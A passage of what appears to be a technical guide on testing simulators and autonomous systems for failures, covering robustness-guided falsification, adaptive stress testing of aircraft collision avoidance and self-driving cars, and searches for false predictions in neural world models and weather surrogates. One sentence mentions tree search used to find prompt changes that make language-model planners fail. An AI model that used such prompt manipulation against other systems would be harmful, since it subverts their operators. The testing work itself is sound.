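These benchmarks have been public for years, so the language models may have seen some of them in training. A private simulator with unhelpful signal names would be a harder test. But larger models generally did better in the study, and much stronger ones are now available. Each step with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds on the transmission, so using a language model to save simulations is worthwhile if each simulation takes an hour, but probably not if it takes a second.

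### When the score misleads the search

Under one transmission requirement, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. To violate it, the optimizer has to keep the engine below 3,000 rpm and still get the car to 35 within four seconds. Suppose that in one run the engine peaks at 4,000 rpm and the car reaches a speed of 20 in those four seconds. The engine condition contributes a score of 1,000 and the speed condition contributes 15. The score for the whole requirement is the higher of the two, 1,000, and it would still be 1,000 if the car had reached 34. Making the car faster doesn't change the score until the engine's peak is within a few rpm of the limit.

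Dividing each signal by its usual range reduces this masking. ForeSee avoids comparing the two numbers by scoring selected parts of the requirement and checking the others only for true or false. Ramezani and colleagues change the rule for "and" so that two positive scores y and s combine to 1/(1/y + 1/s). Scores of 1 and 4 then give 0.8, and lowering the 4 to 2 gives 0.67, whereas the standard rule gives 1 both times. Both parts now affect the result, although the choice of units still determines how much.

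An optimizer has no direction to follow when small changes to the input leave the score unchanged. This often happens with small throttle changes when the requirement concerns which gear the car is in. Abbas and colleagues addressed this by counting how many mode switches separate a simulated trajectory from a violation. One version also measured how close the system was to the next switch. On one navigation problem, random search found a failure in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 47 for the guided search when it counted only switches and 38 when it also measured closeness to the next switch.

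No optimizer can find a failure that the input shape rules out. With smooth inputs, Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry never found a violation of the first-gear requirement, but with step-shaped inputs it found one in all ten runs, after ten simulations on average. Random search improved from one success to ten. This is probably because a sudden change of throttle or brake can force two gear changes in quick succession, which a smooth curve through widely spaced control points can't do. Changing the shape made more difference here than changing the optimizer, so testers whose search finds no violation should repeat it with other shapes before they run more simulations with the same one.

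A monitor can also report failures that aren't there. FalCAuN checks signals only at separate moments and can miss what happens in between. It reported ten violations of the requirement that the last two cars keep returning to a gap of at least 8, but the organisers couldn't confirm them.

### Turning the search on the simulator

To look for errors in the simulator, testers keep the loop and change the score, as in conformance testing. Each input now goes to both the simulator and the reference, and the optimizer minimises

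ε − D(x)

A negative score means the discrepancy exceeds the threshold, which refutes the claim. A simple choice for D is the largest difference between the two runs at any moment. Abbas and colleagues use this measure to define how close two runs are.

Suppose ε is 1 m, and testers run the three cruise-control scenarios from earlier on a reference as well:

| Smallest gap in simulator | Requirement score in simulator | Smallest gap in reference | Largest difference, D | Model score, ε − D |
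|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 5 | 1.5 m | 5.5 m | −4.5 |
| 3 m | 1 | 2.8 m | 0.2 m | 0.8 |
| 1 m | −1 | 1.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.9 |

The requirement score leads the optimizer to the 1 m run, where the simulator is accurate to 10 cm, and away from the 7 m run. In the reference, the gap in the 7 m run falls to 1.5 m and breaks the requirement, even though this run looks the safest of the three. The model score leads the optimizer to the 7 m run.

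Existing tools can do this without a new monitor if testers combine the simulator and the reference into one program and give it the requirement "the difference between the two gaps is always at most ε". The same faults apply. A discrepancy that adds rpm to speed will mostly measure rpm, and smooth inputs can hide an error that appears only after a sudden change. The score still needs a tolerance for small delays.

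The main practical difference is that the reference can be slow or expensive to run. If it is a detailed simulator that takes ten minutes per run, 1,500 runs take more than ten days on one machine. On a test track, even 50 runs might be too many. This favours Bayesian optimization and other methods that get a lot of information from each run.

ARIsTEO already does something similar with its fast approximation, using the original simulator as the reference. When the approximation predicts a failure that the original doesn't reproduce, ARIsTEO refits the approximation. But it checks only the inputs for which the approximation predicts a failure, so it can miss an error that makes a dangerous run look safe, like the 7 m run in the table.

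## Find the most likely failures with adaptive stress testing

A search guided only by a robustness value doesn't account for how likely events are. In the cruise-control example, it might return a run in which the lead car repeatedly stops abruptly on an empty road. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many domains a search can almost always reach a failure, for example by having an oncoming car swerve into our lane too late for us to avoid it. Such swerves do happen, so testers can't just declare them invalid. They need to know which failures are likely enough to worry about.

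*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that a failure occurs. Adaptive stress testing (AST) was designed for the second task. The third needs other methods, which the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers alongside falsification and formal proof.

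### Choosing disturbances step by step

AST treats a test as a sequence of decisions. At each time step, a program called the agent chooses a disturbance, which is a random influence on the system, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's braking. The simulator applies the disturbance, the system under test responds, and the agent receives a reward. Over many runs, the agent learns which disturbances bring the most reward. Researchers call this a Markov decision process and usually solve it with reinforcement learning.

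Testers also have to supply a disturbance model, p(x | s), which gives the probability of disturbance x when the simulator is in state s. The agent's goal is to find the failing run with the highest product of these probabilities. Lee and colleagues use this reward:

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance;
- a bonus R_E if the run ends in failure;
- −d if it doesn't, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

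Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failing run gets the highest total. The miss distance gives the agent something to improve before it has found any failures.

Suppose that in each of three seconds the lead car holds its speed with probability 0.90, brakes gently with probability 0.09 or brakes hard with probability 0.01. The controller behind it reacts too late to long, gentle braking, so three gentle steps cause a collision, and so do two hard ones. With R_E = 100 and natural logarithms, the rewards are:

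| Lead car | Result | Probability | Sum of logs | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, gentle, gentle | Collision | 0.00073 | −7.2 | +100 | 92.8 |
| Hard, hard, hold | Collision | 0.00009 | −9.3 | +100 | 90.7 |
| Hard, hard, hard | Collision | 0.000001 | −13.8 | +100 | 86.2 |
| Hold, hold, hold | Misses by 5 m | 0.729 | −0.3 | −5 | −5.3 |

AST selects gentle braking because it gives every collision the same bonus regardless of severity, and gentle braking is about eight times as likely as the next most likely collision. A search for the lowest robustness value might well return three hard steps instead.

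The bonus R_E has to be large enough for a run with a collision to earn the highest total reward. If R_E were zero, the run without a collision would have the highest total, and the agent would learn not to disturb the lead car.

Many disturbances, such as wind speed, vary continuously, so the model gives probability densities instead of probabilities. The densities are useful for ranking runs, but they are not the chance of an accident.

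### Tree search, deep learning and random seeds

For some simple models, including certain bank loss models, a formula gives the most likely failure. For other models, the agent has to search for it, and most AST studies do this with either Monte Carlo tree search or deep reinforcement learning.

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance that the agent has tried. At each point it follows the branch with the highest value of

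Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q(s, x) is the average reward from state s onward after the agent chooses disturbance x there. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, x) is the number of times the agent chose x there. The second term is large for branches that the agent has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of this term. When the agent reaches a state that isn't in the tree, it adds the state, finishes the run with random disturbances, and uses the result to update Q along the path.

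With continuous disturbances, the agent could add new branches forever and never learn much about any of them. The algorithm therefore allows only about kN^α branches after N visits. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 25 branches after 100 visits.

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes the simulator's state and outputs a probability distribution over disturbances. After each batch of runs, training raises the probability of disturbances that led to higher rewards. The network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, whereas the tree search learns about each branch separately.

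Many simulators don't expose their state. Lee and colleagues, for instance, had only a compiled version of the aircraft software they tested, so they controlled the random seed, a number that determines what a random-number generator produces. The agent picks a seed at each step, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance. Because the same seeds always produce the same run, the agent can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it from the start. The simulator only has to report the probability of each disturbance, whether the run has failed, and the miss distance.

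However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the agent can't make small adjustments to a promising disturbance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn et al., 2026) instead uses a neural network that remembers earlier observations, which helps it infer the simulator's hidden state. The paper's agent steers several ships to provoke a collision with a ship under test.

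Researchers have also applied AST to language models. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes earlier work that used tree search to find prompt changes that make language-model planners fail.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how fast to climb or descend. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing the system to replace an older one, TCAS. They counted a run as a failure if two aircraft had a near mid-air collision, meaning they came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, with probabilities from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

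The researchers drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a distribution chosen to make near collisions likely, and ran 2,000 iterations of tree search on each. The search found a near collision from 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. In one failure, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot's aircraft was by then the lower one, so the climb took it back towards the other.

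With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In some of the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X gave them all the same climb rate, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The search found this real design fault without guidance on where to look, which is good evidence for the method.

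Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulators and rewarded the agent for making one fail but not the other. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. The difference is consistent with random simulations in which ACAS X was safer, but counts from an adversarial search don't measure how often either system would fail in service.

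### A pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared the two solvers on a simulated car approaching a crossing at about 11 m/s. The agent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision, and distances are measured from the middle of the car's lane.

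| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m away | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The paper concludes that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but that isn't true of the 4 m scenario. The paper also multiplies the average step count for one tree search run by 100, to allow for repeated runs. One tree search in the 4 m scenario took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, far fewer than deep learning used.

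The rewards are better evidence for deep learning. Tree search had trouble reducing unnecessary sensor noise to zero, which lowered its rewards. But when the researchers recalculated the rewards without noise, deep learning had still found the more likely collision in every scenario.

In the 4 m scenario, the car hit a pedestrian who simply kept walking, because it ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. To fix this flaw, the designers need to make the car monitor the pavement too. In the other two scenarios, the researchers blamed the pedestrian, so those collisions revealed nothing for the designers to fix.

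### A predictor of flight paths

AST can also test a predictive model. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied it to the trajectory predictor in a commercial flight management system then under development. The predictor uses an aircraft's planned waypoints and the wind to predict its path as a series of straight lines and arcs. The researchers counted a failure when an arc's stated length differed too much from the length implied by its angle and radius.

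This test needs no outside reference because it looks for predictions that contradict themselves. A contradiction proves that something is wrong with the predictor. But a consistent prediction can still be false, so the test can't replace a comparison with real flights.

The predictor was slow to run and needed the whole flight plan at once. Moss and colleagues therefore let the tree search choose all the waypoints and winds first, then ran the predictor once and calculated the reward at the end. They gave each method 5,000 runs:

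| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | Run 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Random simulation | 5 | Run 128 |
| Sampling from a database of real routes | 0 | – |

The 4,394 failures came from a smaller number of faults in the predictor, because once the search had found a failure, it mostly produced variations on it. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. Some failures that only AST found were more informative. In one, two waypoints lay about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about three nautical miles beyond its intended end.

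The reward also favoured severe failures. A failing run scored 100 × (log p − d), where d becomes more negative as the error grows. The multiplier raises the score only if the number in brackets is positive. With log p = −50, a slight failure with d = −5 would score −4,500, while a near miss with d = 5 would score −55. The search could therefore miss small errors in likely flight plans, which matter if the aim is to find the most likely failure.

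### Repeated and unavoidable failures

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used AST to find 25 failures at a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, the lead car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

To get more variety, they replaced the fixed bonus with one that grew with the average distance between a new failure's path and the paths already found. The search then returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, four in which the lead car braked too little, and six in which the second car came too close to the first. However, an unusual failure can now rank above a more likely one.

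To deal with unavoidable collisions, they changed the definition of failure so that a collision counted only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a chosen fraction of the run. These driving rules include formulas for safe distances and for how hard a car must brake once it is too close. In a separate test with one car and one pedestrian, most collisions found with the ordinary reward weren't the car's fault. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. The new definition makes the results more useful to designers, but it can hide collisions that the car could have avoided only by being more cautious than the rules require.

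These problems persist in recent work on a much better driving system. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. A vehicle cut in front of the truck while the AST agent added errors to the truck's estimate of its position. Random simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs, although a simple academic driving model crashed in 40% of its runs. After training, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

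However, AST's collisions followed similar patterns, and they weren't the most likely ones. Their log-probabilities averaged −2,870, compared with −1,491 for collisions found by diffusion-based failure sampling. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced this method, which trains a generative model on disturbances, keeps those that bring the system closest to failure, retrains on them and repeats. It is designed to sample failures of every kind in proportion to their likelihood. It found only nine collisions in 300 runs and used over 20 times as much computation per collision as AST. Four of the nine were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could.

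Warner and colleagues also found that AST's results depended heavily on its settings. With a learning rate of 0.0003, 96% of training runs ended in a collision, but with 0.001 or 0.00005, only 3% did. If the planner had been slightly safer, a badly tuned search might have found no collisions.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, acknowledge that AST can settle on a local optimum. They also argue that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and it applies to each failure separately, not to their total probability. A thousand other failures, each a tenth as likely as the most likely one, would together be 100 times as likely as it.

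### When the disturbance model is wrong

Testers usually base the disturbance model on recorded data or expert judgement, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. Data are scarcest for rare events, and small errors in the probabilities of those events can change the ranking of failures. In the cruise-control example, suppose the lead car really brakes hard with probability 0.03 and holds its speed with probability 0.88. The sequence "hard, hard, hold" then has a probability of 0.00079, making it more likely than three gentle steps, at 0.00073.

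Treating each step as independent can cause a much larger error. A driver who has started to brake gently will probably continue. If the probability of continuing is 0.8, three gentle braking steps in a row have a probability of 0.09 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.058, about 80 times the original figure. The disturbance model can account for this if the simulator's state records that the lead car is already braking.

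The main applications all had weaknesses of this kind. In the pedestrian study, the simulated pedestrians held their course on average, whatever the car did. ACAS X gives pilots an early traffic alert, but Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the alert's effect, so the researchers judged sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft to be even rarer than their model implied. Moss and colleagues drew waypoints from a distribution that an expert had set, and it sometimes put two waypoints in the same place. They found no failures when they used their sample of real routes.

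Warner and colleagues used the largest sensor noise that a specification would allow, so that they wouldn't have to measure real noise. They reason that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is sensible for the size of the errors, but it doesn't cover their pattern. A miscalibrated sensor might always place the other vehicle ten centimetres too far to the left. Each error would be well within the specification, but a model with independent errors would give a long run of errors in the same direction an extremely low probability, so AST would rank the resulting collision far too low.

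Testers can search for the most likely false prediction instead of the most likely crash by using the model score, ε − D, as the miss distance. Sharing random seeds between the model and the reference, as Lee and colleagues did for ACAS X and TCAS, doesn't guarantee that both receive the same disturbances, because the same seed can produce different disturbances once their states differ.

Testers should also assign probabilities only to what the deployed planner doesn't choose. Only one in a thousand ordinary stops was on the slippery patch, so AST would penalise a run that went there, even though the route planner crosses the patch on every trip. Testers can avoid this by letting the agent choose routes freely and applying the log-probability only to things like weather, sensor noise and other drivers.

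## Search a learned neural simulator for false predictions

The methods in the last two sections need only a runnable simulator and a score, so they also work with a neural network simulator. But a learned simulator makes different kinds of errors from physics code, and testers can search it in a way that physics code rarely allows.

A hand-written simulator of colliding carts calculates their new speeds from an equation for momentum, so its predictions always conserve momentum, apart from rounding. A neural network estimates the speeds from recorded examples, and usually nothing in it enforces conservation of momentum. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) reports that models which predict video typically violate the laws of motion. Adding physical knowledge or a conventional simulator helps but doesn't eliminate the violations.

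A neural network's errors can also be irregular. The network can be accurate for one starting position and badly wrong for a similar one, so testers can't assume that a good result holds for similar inputs. By contrast, when the braking formula uses the wrong friction, its error grows with the square of the speed, so a few measurements reveal the pattern.

Testers can easily get gradients from a neural simulator. Standard software can calculate how a small change to each of the network's inputs would change its output, and an optimizer can use the results to adjust thousands of inputs at once. For a conventional weather model, programmers have to write a separate program to calculate gradients, and Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) note in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* that writing it takes a lot of time and resources.

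Many learned simulators are latent world models. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses that list and the next action to calculate the list for the next moment. To check a prediction, testers can encode the real outcome and compare its list with the predicted one, or train a small program called a probe to read positions from the predicted list.

### Two ways to detect a false prediction

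A realistic appearance is weak evidence that a prediction is true. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), researchers started four AI weather models from random noise instead of real weather. Two of them, Aurora and SFNO, turned the noise into realistic weather maps.

Testers can detect a false prediction by comparing it with a reference, which gives the discrepancy D(x). They can also check whether it breaks a law it must obey, such as conservation of mass or energy, or the rule that solid objects don't pass through each other. Like the consistency test of predicted flight paths, this check needs no reference, so it is practical to run on every prediction.

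Suppose a 2 kg cart, A, rolls at 3 m/s into a stationary 1 kg cart, B, on a track with no friction. The total momentum before the collision is 6 kg·m/s, and the total kinetic energy is 9 J. The momentum residual is the amount by which a prediction breaks the law:

r = (2 × new speed of A + 1 × new speed of B) − 6

The carts have sticky pads, so they really move off together at 2 m/s. The table compares this outcome with three predictions:

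| | New speed of A | New speed of B | Momentum residual | Change in kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 0 | −3 J |
| Prediction 1 | 1.5 m/s | 4 m/s | +1 kg·m/s | +1.25 J |
| Prediction 2 | 3 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction 3 | 1 m/s | 4 m/s | 0 | 0 |

Testers can tell from the residual that prediction 1 is false without pushing a real cart. In prediction 2, cart A has passed through cart B. Momentum and energy both balance, so testers need a separate check that A stays behind B. Prediction 3 passes all of these checks but is still false because it describes carts that bounce apart.

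Testers also have to state the law correctly. The sticky pads turn 3 J of kinetic energy into heat, so a check that kinetic energy stays the same would reject the real outcome and accept prediction 3.

Residuals miss errors in which the model applies the right law to the wrong facts. On the slippery patch, the braking formula balances the car's energy exactly, but its prediction is off by 15.3 m because it uses the wrong friction value. For weather models, *PhysXAI* (2026) therefore treats physical consistency and forecast error as separate quantities.

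*Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a network can have a low training loss and still make very wrong predictions. The researchers trained networks to satisfy the equations for fluid moving in a box, but gave them the wrong Reynolds number, which measures a fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity. They then searched for the wrong value that caused the largest error while the training loss, which measures how badly a network breaks the equations, stayed below 0.01. With a Reynolds number of 40 instead of 100, the loss was only 0.004, but the predicted flow had an error of 128%, which is worse than predicting no flow at all. The loss didn't reveal the problem because it measured how well the network fit equations that contained the wrong Reynolds number.

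### A search over valid inputs

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang et al., 2026) uses a search method called BasinLens to compare world models with the environments they imitate. The main test uses PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal. The world model, LeWorldModel, receives three frames and predicts three later ones.

An input consisted of the starting positions of the agent, the block and the goal. Each of the six coordinates could take five values, which gives 15,625 combinations. Removing those in which the objects were too close together left 12,016 valid inputs. The simulator accepts all of them as ordinary starting positions, so an impossible input could not explain a failure.

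They ran each chosen input with eight random seeds and used a probe to read the positions from the model's predictions. The score was the average of the four largest errors at the last predicted step. They subtracted a penalty if the agent hardly touched or moved the block, so that the search would favour runs with more interaction.

BasinLens works as follows:

1. It tests three random inputs.
2. It uses Bayesian optimization to pick the 16 most promising untested inputs from the whole list.
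3. It takes the four worst inputs found so far and adds every untested valid input that differs from one of them in a single coordinate.
4. It ranks all these candidates, tests the top one, and returns to step 2 until the search budget runs out.

Step 3 looks for worse errors near those already found. The researchers also tested Bayesian optimization on its own, without that step. The table shows how often each method found an input with a score of at least 1.60, in 64 runs per method:

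| Inputs tested per run | Random search | Bayesian optimization | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

Both adaptive methods were much better than random search. The evidence that BasinLens is better than Bayesian optimization is weaker. BasinLens was slightly behind at the two smaller budgets, and its lead at a budget of 64 could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Its average best score at that budget was also higher (1.572 against 1.547), and this difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0027).

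If 64 random inputs include one of these errors about 11% of the time, as the random-search result suggests, then only about 20 of the 12,016 inputs reach the threshold. Even BasinLens missed all of them in 45% of its runs.

This doesn't measure the failure rate in actual use, because real starting positions may not be spread evenly over the grid. The threshold also has no special meaning for safety, so a tester with a safety claim would use the claim's ε instead.

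### Rechecking failures on fresh seeds and nearby inputs

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep some that were high by luck. Shi and colleagues therefore retested their selected inputs after the search ended, and didn't let the new results change the selection.

They first retested inputs from a smaller list of 576, using 16 new random seeds. BasinLens had selected 27 different inputs, 24 of which had complete results. Those 24 had an average score of 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the simulator's default starting position, so the errors were repeatable but only moderately worse than normal. BasinLens had little advantage on this list, since inputs selected by random search averaged 1.292 and those selected by Bayesian optimization averaged 1.278.

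In the second recheck, the researchers tested whether a failure was an isolated point or part of a wider region. They took the eight highest-scoring inputs from another list of 3,510, moved one coordinate at a time to the next value on the grid, and ran these neighbours and the original inputs on new seeds. The average score was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random inputs. When they repeated the search and the recheck with different seeds, the gap was smaller but still clear, with averages of 0.997, 0.653 and 0.648.

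This is the stronger of the two results because a planner is more likely to encounter a region of bad predictions than a single bad point. Designers can also exclude a region more easily than scattered points.

The probe could have caused some of the measured errors. On ordinary frames, its estimate of the agent's position in PushT was wrong by about 20 pixels on average. In a second task, TwoRooms, however, changing only where the agent started raised the error in the agent's predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the probe's error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66. Most of that increase probably came from the world model. In the model's predictions, the agent stopped advancing after the first few steps, but the real agent kept going.

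Shi and colleagues also report failures of another model, DINO-WM, in a task with a gap in a wall. In 92 of the 900 layouts they singled out for testing, the agent went through the gap but the model predicted that it would stay on its original side. Staying there is physically possible, so testers would need the reference to detect this error.

The largest prediction errors didn't always reduce a planner's progress the most. The researchers compared ranking plans with LeWorldModel to ranking them with the true simulator, on three groups of four starting positions. Using the world model reduced progress towards the goal by 0.443 in the group with the highest prediction errors, 0.471 in the group with middling errors and 0.328 in the random group. Twelve starting positions are too few for a firm conclusion, but testers who care about a planner's decisions should probably search for errors that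 change those decisions.

### When a simpler search is enough

BasinLens was most useful when the inputs included different kinds of quantities that affected one another, such as the positions of an agent, a block and a goal. When the researchers varied only one factor, Bayesian optimization found one of the worst 2% of inputs in 87.5% of runs and BasinLens did in 86.7%. On a list of 431 combinations, random search found one of the worst 5% in 82.8% of runs and standard BasinLens did in 80.3%. Two modified versions of BasinLens did so in about 96%.

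The researchers also searched for short sequences of Atari game actions that led two other models, DIAMOND and IRIS, to make bad predictions. In all four of these studies, random search or Bayesian optimization did best. Random search takes almost no effort to set up, so testers should run it first and use the result to judge whether a more complicated method is worthwhile.

### Neural models of fluids and weather

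BasinLens doesn't use gradients. They are more useful for scientific surrogates, which are neural networks that replace slow simulations called solvers, because a surrogate's input may be a whole map of temperatures or wind speeds. The solver can serve as the reference.

Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, searched for small changes to the input that would make such networks wrong. With M for the network, R for the solver, x for the original input and δ for the change, Sun compared several scores for the optimizer to maximise:

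- how much the network's output changes, ‖M(x + δ) − M(x)‖;
- how far the new output is from the solver's old answer, ‖M(x + δ) − R(x)‖;
- how far the new output is from the solver's new answer, ‖M(x + δ) − R(x + δ)‖;
- for one problem, how badly the output breaks the physical equations.

Only the third is the discrepancy at the changed input. The first two can be large even for a perfect network, because changing the starting flow usually changes the real outcome too. The table shows the average discrepancy each search reached when allowed the largest changes, and its numbers are comparable only within a row. The Burgers equation is a simplified model of fluid flow, Darcy flow is flow through porous material, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids more generally.

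| Problem | Change in output | Old answer | New answer | Physical equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 | – |
| Darcy flow | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.025 |
| Navier–Stokes | 191 | 89 | 325 | – |

The search guided by the physical equations made no progress, reaching about 0.0245 whether it could change 100 cells of the porous material or 875. A residual is useful for rejecting predictions, but here it was a poor guide to where the largest errors were.

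Sun's most effective search usually calculated gradients through both the network and the solver. This takes a lot of memory and is impossible when the reference is a real road. Testers can instead take the gradient through the network alone and still compare the network with the solver's new answer, but this found smaller errors in most of Sun's tests.

A study of typhoons shows why the solver has to run again. Pu and colleagues used gradients to search FuXi, a neural weather model, for the small change to the starting weather that would most alter a five-day forecast. For Typhoon Chanthu, the change moved the predicted track by more than 1,400 km. The same change in WRF, a conventional physics-based model, also moved the track by more than 1,400 km, so FuXi had probably captured a real sensitivity of the atmosphere. A score based only on the change in output would have counted the shift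 in FuXi's forecast as a failure.

As with images, it is hard to say which maps are valid inputs. Sun limited the size of the changes, but those that caused the largest errors in the Burgers and Navier–Stokes problems contained many fine ripples, which might never occur in a real flow. Pu and colleagues removed features smaller than about 200 km from the gradient and kept the change about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting weather. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) instead uses a generative weather model to propose changes that resemble natural variation. In one test, *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025) starts a model from completely random conditions. This shows whether the model recovers from nonsense, but a bad forecast from such a start wouldn't refute a claim about real weather.

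If running a physics model takes too much computation, testers can use a second neural model as a filter. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes a search for starting conditions that improve the forecasts of one neural model, GraphCast. The researchers accepted a change only if it also improved the forecasts of another, Pangu-Weather. Testers looking for failures could use a similar filter to spot responses peculiar to one model, but it would miss any error that both models shared.

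The best evidence that random testing underestimates the worst error comes from a related problem. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, simulated scientific surrogates running on optical processors. They varied 32 hardware settings, such as the alignment of the optical parts, within their tolerances, but did not vary the surrogates' inputs. In all 120 surrogates, a targeted search found an error 1.06 to 2.71 times as large as the worst from 1,000 random settings. They tried 100,000 random settings on four of the surrogates, and none produced an error as large as the search found. In most of the problems, 30 steps of gradient search from near the middle of the range worked better than any other single method.

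Roy and colleagues also rechecked their results with new random manufacturing errors. In 116 of the 120 surrogates, the settings the search found were still at least as bad as the worst of 200 random devices. In the other four, the random errors mattered about as much as the settings, so the original results were partly due to one unlucky draw of errors.

### Attacks that alter what the model sees

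Many papers on "adversarial" testing of world models study a different problem, in which an attacker changes the model's observations, often by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker as someone who can change the observation but not the true state of the world. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for effective attacks of this kind.

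These results show that someone who can tamper with the camera feed could mislead the model, but they can't refute a claim about its accuracy when the camera is working normally.

The same change to an input can belong to either problem. Suppose a weather model's starting data show one region as a degree warmer. If the air there really is warmer, the future weather will also be different, so testers should compare the forecast with a new run of the reference. If someone has tampered with the thermometers, the weather hasn't changed, so testers should compare the forecast with the original run. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) studies this kind of tampering. If a safety claim is meant to hold under tampering, the people making it should state that and include altered observations in the set of valid inputs.

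### Why fixed benchmarks do not replace a search

Several benchmarks test learned simulators on basic physics. *SPAR* (2026) describes some of the main ones. IntPhys 2 tests whether a model responds differently to possible and impossible events, and Physics-IQ tests how well a model continues recordings of real events. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) introduces another, a fixed exam on the principles that hidden objects continue to exist and solid objects stay solid.

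A benchmark gives every model the same cases, which makes models easy to compare. But its designers choose the cases without knowing where a particular model is weak. In the PushT experiment, a benchmark of 64 random starting positions would have had about an 11% chance of including an error above the threshold, the same as one run of random search. A larger benchmark would help, but the number of combinations grows much faster than anyone can add cases.

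Developers can also train a model on cases similar to those in a benchmark. The object-permanence benchmark, for example, comes with training data for the same kinds of tasks, which was used to train a model. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but a higher benchmark score afterwards is weaker evidence about situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

Many benchmarks also score videos for plausibility, but a plausible video can be a false prediction. A video of a dropped glass shattering might look natural even if the real glass would survive the fall. A robot that relied on that video would wrongly expect the glass to break.

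Testers can still use benchmarks to choose where to start a search. In *PhyGround* (2026), human reviewers agreed that videos from several recent models broke physical laws, showing objects that did not rebound after a collision and glass that did not shatter. Testers could start from one of these scenes and vary the speed, material and angle of impact to see how far the failure extends.

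## Choose the physical experiments most likely to prove the model wrong

Most of the searches so far used another program as the reference, so testers could run it hundreds or thousands of times. On a test track or in a laboratory, they may get only a few dozen runs, so they have to choose conditions for each run where a wrong model would make a visibly wrong prediction.

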